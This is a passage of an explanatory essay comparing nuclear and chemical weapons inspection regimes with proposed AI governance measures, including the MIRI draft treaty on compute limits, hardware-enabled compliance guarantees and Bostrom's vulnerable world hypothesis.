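Iran signed a protocol in 2003 but never ratified it. It applied the protocol voluntarily until 2006 and again from 2016, under its nuclear deal with six world powers. It stopped in February 2021, almost three years after the United States left the deal. In July 2025, after Israeli and American air strikes on its nuclear sites, Iran passed a law suspending cooperation with the agency, even though its basic agreement from the 1970s was binding.

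In 1993 the agency, relying partly on intelligence from member states, demanded a special inspection of two sites in North Korea, which refused. North Korea expelled the inspectors in 2002, announced its withdrawal from the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. An agreement on the 1972 model lasts only while the state belongs to the treaty, so withdrawal also ends the inspections.

Inspectors could not stop either government. But a state that refuses them entry or leaves a treaty does so in public, which gives other governments time to respond. Their response may not work, and sanctions did not make North Korea give up its weapons.

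### Challenge inspections for chemical weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, allows more demanding inspections. Any member can request a "challenge inspection" of any place in another member's territory, and the accused state has no right to refuse. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons in The Hague sends the inspectors.

The accused state gets at least 12 hours' notice before the team reaches the country. The state then has up to 108 hours to let the team into the site, while inspectors watch the exits and check departing vehicles. Once inside, they normally have no more than 84 hours.

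The state protects its secrets through "managed access". It can put away papers, cover equipment, log off computers, or limit inspectors to a few rooms they choose at random. If it withholds something, it must make every reasonable effort to show in another way that it is obeying the treaty. For example, a defence laboratory might cover a control panel but let inspectors sample the air beside it.

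The organization's 41-member executive council can stop an inspection that it considers frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty. It must decide within 12 hours, and at least three-quarters of all its members (31) must vote to stop the inspection. The accuser and the accused cannot vote. If the council does nothing, the inspection goes ahead, so delay and abstention do not help the accused state.

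No member has ever requested a challenge inspection. An accuser might have to reveal how it learned of the site, and would be embarrassed if the team found nothing. The accused state could use the five days to move evidence or, if innocent, might retaliate with a request of its own. The first request will also look more hostile the longer the power goes unused. Governments have preferred quieter methods, such as asking for clarification or inviting experts to test samples, as Britain did after the Salisbury poisoning of 2018. The threat of inspection may have deterred some violations, but nobody can show this.

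American law added its own limits. Under the implementing act of 1998, officials first ask a site's owner for consent. If the owner refuses, a routine inspection requires an administrative warrant, which officials can get without evidence of a crime, while a challenge inspection requires a criminal warrant based on probable cause. The treaty permits this because it lets a state take account of its constitutional rules on searches. American companies therefore keep their Fourth Amendment protection during international inspections. The comparable law on nuclear inspections, which Counsel Stack reproduces, allows a visit under the Additional Protocol only after officials give the owner or operator written notice.

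But the 1998 act lets the president refuse any inspection that might threaten national security, and nothing in the treaty permits that. While the warrant rule protects private owners and leaves the decision to a judge, the president's veto protects the government itself, including the military sites that other countries would most want to see.

### A draft treaty for AI

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues adapt many of these rules to AI. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research group that fears superintelligence (AI far better than people at every mental task) would cause human extinction. Their draft treaty would have the United States and China lead a worldwide halt to progress towards superintelligence.

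Within 120 days, each country would have to put any cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, in a declared facility. Inspectors would monitor the chips there and could use cameras, measure power and network traffic, and rerun declared jobs to see whether the results match. If these methods could not rule out forbidden training, the chips would have to stay switched off.

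The draft bans training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> operations. Runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors who are physically present, and either country can refuse. Smaller runs need no approval. The inspectors may examine the developer's code and data under supervision, but may not take data or storage devices away.

A country could face at most 20 challenge inspections a year. The inspected country would have to approve the team's members and open the site within 24 hours of the decision to inspect. The team could report only what bears on the treaty.

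| | Where inspectors may go | Who can stop an inspection | How their powers can grow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1972 nuclear model, routine visits | Agreed points at declared sites | The state, which then risks a report to the Security Council | The agency and the state must both agree |
| Additional Protocol | Undeclared places too, for a stated reason | The state, at the same risk | Each state must accept a new text |
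| Chemical challenge inspection | Any place in a member's territory | Three-quarters of the council | An amendment fails if any member votes against it |
| MIRI draft, challenge inspection | Any suspected site | The United States or China, acting alone | The United States and China agree |

The last row shows a serious weakness. The treaty's council would begin with only two members, the United States and China, and would have to approve each challenge inspection unanimously, so either could block an inspection of its own territory. Scher and colleagues presumably accept this because neither government would sign otherwise, and they expect both to keep spying on each other. If spying produced credible evidence of a violation, the draft would allow "protective actions", from sabotage to military strikes. Although inspections would need the council's approval in advance, the council would review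 protective actions only afterwards. If that review also required unanimity, the country that carried out the action could veto a finding against itself.

Other members would also have less protection than they have against the nuclear agency. The two leading powers could amend the treaty for everybody. A country that objected could leave after 12 months' notice, but only by giving up or disabling its large chip clusters, and it could still face military action.

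Emergency changes have a better safeguard. The head of the treaty's technical body could lower the training limit or widen the research ban at once, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it, so supporters of the wider power would have to win a vote to keep it. The draft does not forbid issuing the same change again on day 31, whereas the FRONTIER Act forbids reissuing an emergency order based on the same facts.

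Inspectors' powers would also have to grow if AI research continued. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls to a third each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10<sup>24</sup> operations to train now would take only 10<sup>22</sup> just over four years from now, which 16 H100 chips can do in about a week. The threshold for inspection would have to keep falling to remain effective, and would eventually cover home computers.

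The proposed treaty would therefore restrict the research. Officials would interview AI researchers, track where they work and place auditors in some organizations. A researcher could ask the technical body to reconsider a restriction, but only states could use the treaty's dispute procedure. National courts might help researchers, though a free-speech ruling in favor of an American researcher could put the United States in breach of the treaty.

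Scher and colleagues admit that governments could misuse these powers. They answer that without a treaty, a handful of people might control a superintelligence, which would be a greater threat to freedom. This argument is persuasive only if superintelligence is fairly close and a treaty could delay it. They also suggest narrow powers, transparency and control by several countries, but their draft treaty protects governments' secrets in more detail than it protects individuals.

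### Proving compliance without revealing secrets

Inspectors would be less threatening if they could learn whether someone had kept a rule without learning anything else. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes building this into the chips. Each AI chip would share a tamper-proof case with a second processor that monitors all data going in and out. This processor could sign a statement such as "this model was trained with less than *X* total FLOP" (arithmetic operations), and the chip's owner would not have to reveal the exact number, the data or the model. If someone opened the case, the device would erase its signing key and could also destroy the chip.

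The design would be open for anyone to examine, because there may be no inspector whom every government would trust to look deep inside its AI program (*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, 2025).

The same device could also block forbidden work. The chip's owner, one government or a group of governments could control its rules, and who controls them matters more than the engineering. A chip that only signs statements leaves its owner free to break a rule and face the consequences. If a single government controls a chip that enforces rules, officials can add new ones by software update, and users have nothing to challenge in court until the chip blocks a job.

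Petrie and colleagues recognize the danger and suggest that several major states should have to approve each rule. That would stop one government from using the system for its own political ends, but not a group of governments that all wanted to suppress the same thing. They also suggest that chips could stop working unless they received an update every three months or so. This expiry date restrains the user instead of the government, because officials could shut down a company's chips by withholding the update.

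They argue that states might keep such an agreement voluntarily. In their model, it holds if a state that breaks it has at most a 75 per cent chance of winning the AI race, sees at least a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe, and values victory at no more than about 1.5 times the agreement. As a rough check, suppose the agreement is worth 1 and both defeat and catastrophe are worth 0. At these limits, cheating is worth 0.9 × 0.75 × 1.5, or about 1.01, which is almost the same as keeping the agreement. Detecting the cheating early enough to cut the chance of winning to 50 per cent lowers its value to about 0.68. But for a leader who sees only a 2 per cent chance of catastrophe and values victory at twice the agreement, cheating with a 50 per cent chance of winning is worth 0.98 × 0.5 × 2, or 0.98. That is just below the value of the agreement, so a little distrust of the other side could persuade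 the leader to cheat.

None of this exists yet in a form that rival states could rely on. Existing chips have some security features, but Petrie and colleagues expect strong physical protection and reliable methods of checking to take several years. In late 2025, Scher and colleagues still thought that chips able to resist a capable government were two to five years away. Even a perfect device could not detect whether someone looking for a software flaw meant to repair or exploit it.

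Researchers are also testing methods that need no special chip. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) measured the electric current in one Nvidia GPU model to check declared workloads, including cases where training was hidden inside the ordinary work of answering users. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way for a data centre to prove it ran no undeclared jobs, but leaves open which jobs governments should allow. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) likewise examines whether verification is technically feasible and sets aside law and sovereignty. A method that reveals little about the work it checks can still enforce a bad rule, so limits on who writes the rules would matter even if the technology worked.

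### The case for watching everyone

Inspection treaties rely on dangerous work happening in few enough places to inspect. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom considered a case where it could happen almost anywhere, imagining that physicists had discovered how to make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. A few people among billions would use it, and punishing them afterwards would not undo the destruction of cities.

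His hypothesis is that some level of technology would almost certainly devastate civilization unless the world changed from its present state, in which the police cannot prevent every serious crime, no authority can make states cooperate, and people have widely different motives. The Next Web (2019) lists the four responses he considered: restricting technology, making dangerous motives rarer, extremely effective policing and effective global government. For the policing, he described everyone wearing a device with cameras and microphones, and AI searching the recordings for signs of bomb-making. He thought nobody could be confident that the hypothesis was false, but he did not say it was true or recommend building this system now.

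The argument challenges rights enforced after the fact. A warrant requires some reason for suspicion, and in Bostrom's example there may be none until it is too late. If one unnoticed person can destroy a city, any privacy leaves some risk.

The strongest reply is that such a system would itself be a catastrophic risk. In *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan argued that past totalitarian states weakened partly because new leaders lost faith in the system and could see freer countries doing better. A world government would leave no freer countries to compare with, and better surveillance would help it find doubters before they gained power, so its rule might last indefinitely. Countries could not leave this system as they can leave a nuclear treaty. Bostrom accepted that the surveillance he described could make tyranny more likely.

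The economist Robin Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubted that technology is making the world more vulnerable in this way and warned against relying too heavily on governance. Nobody has good estimates of the danger of tyranny or of a dangerous invention, but a government that builds the system risks tyranny immediately to protect against an invention that may never come.

Unlike Bostrom's bomb, a leading AI model still takes thousands of specialized chips to train, in buildings that are hard to hide. Inspectors can watch those buildings without watching everyone. If more efficient training methods made it possible to train dangerous models on a home computer, inspecting those buildings would no longer be enough. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor home computers and think it would be wrong to try, which is partly why they argue for restricting research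 while the chips are still easy to find.
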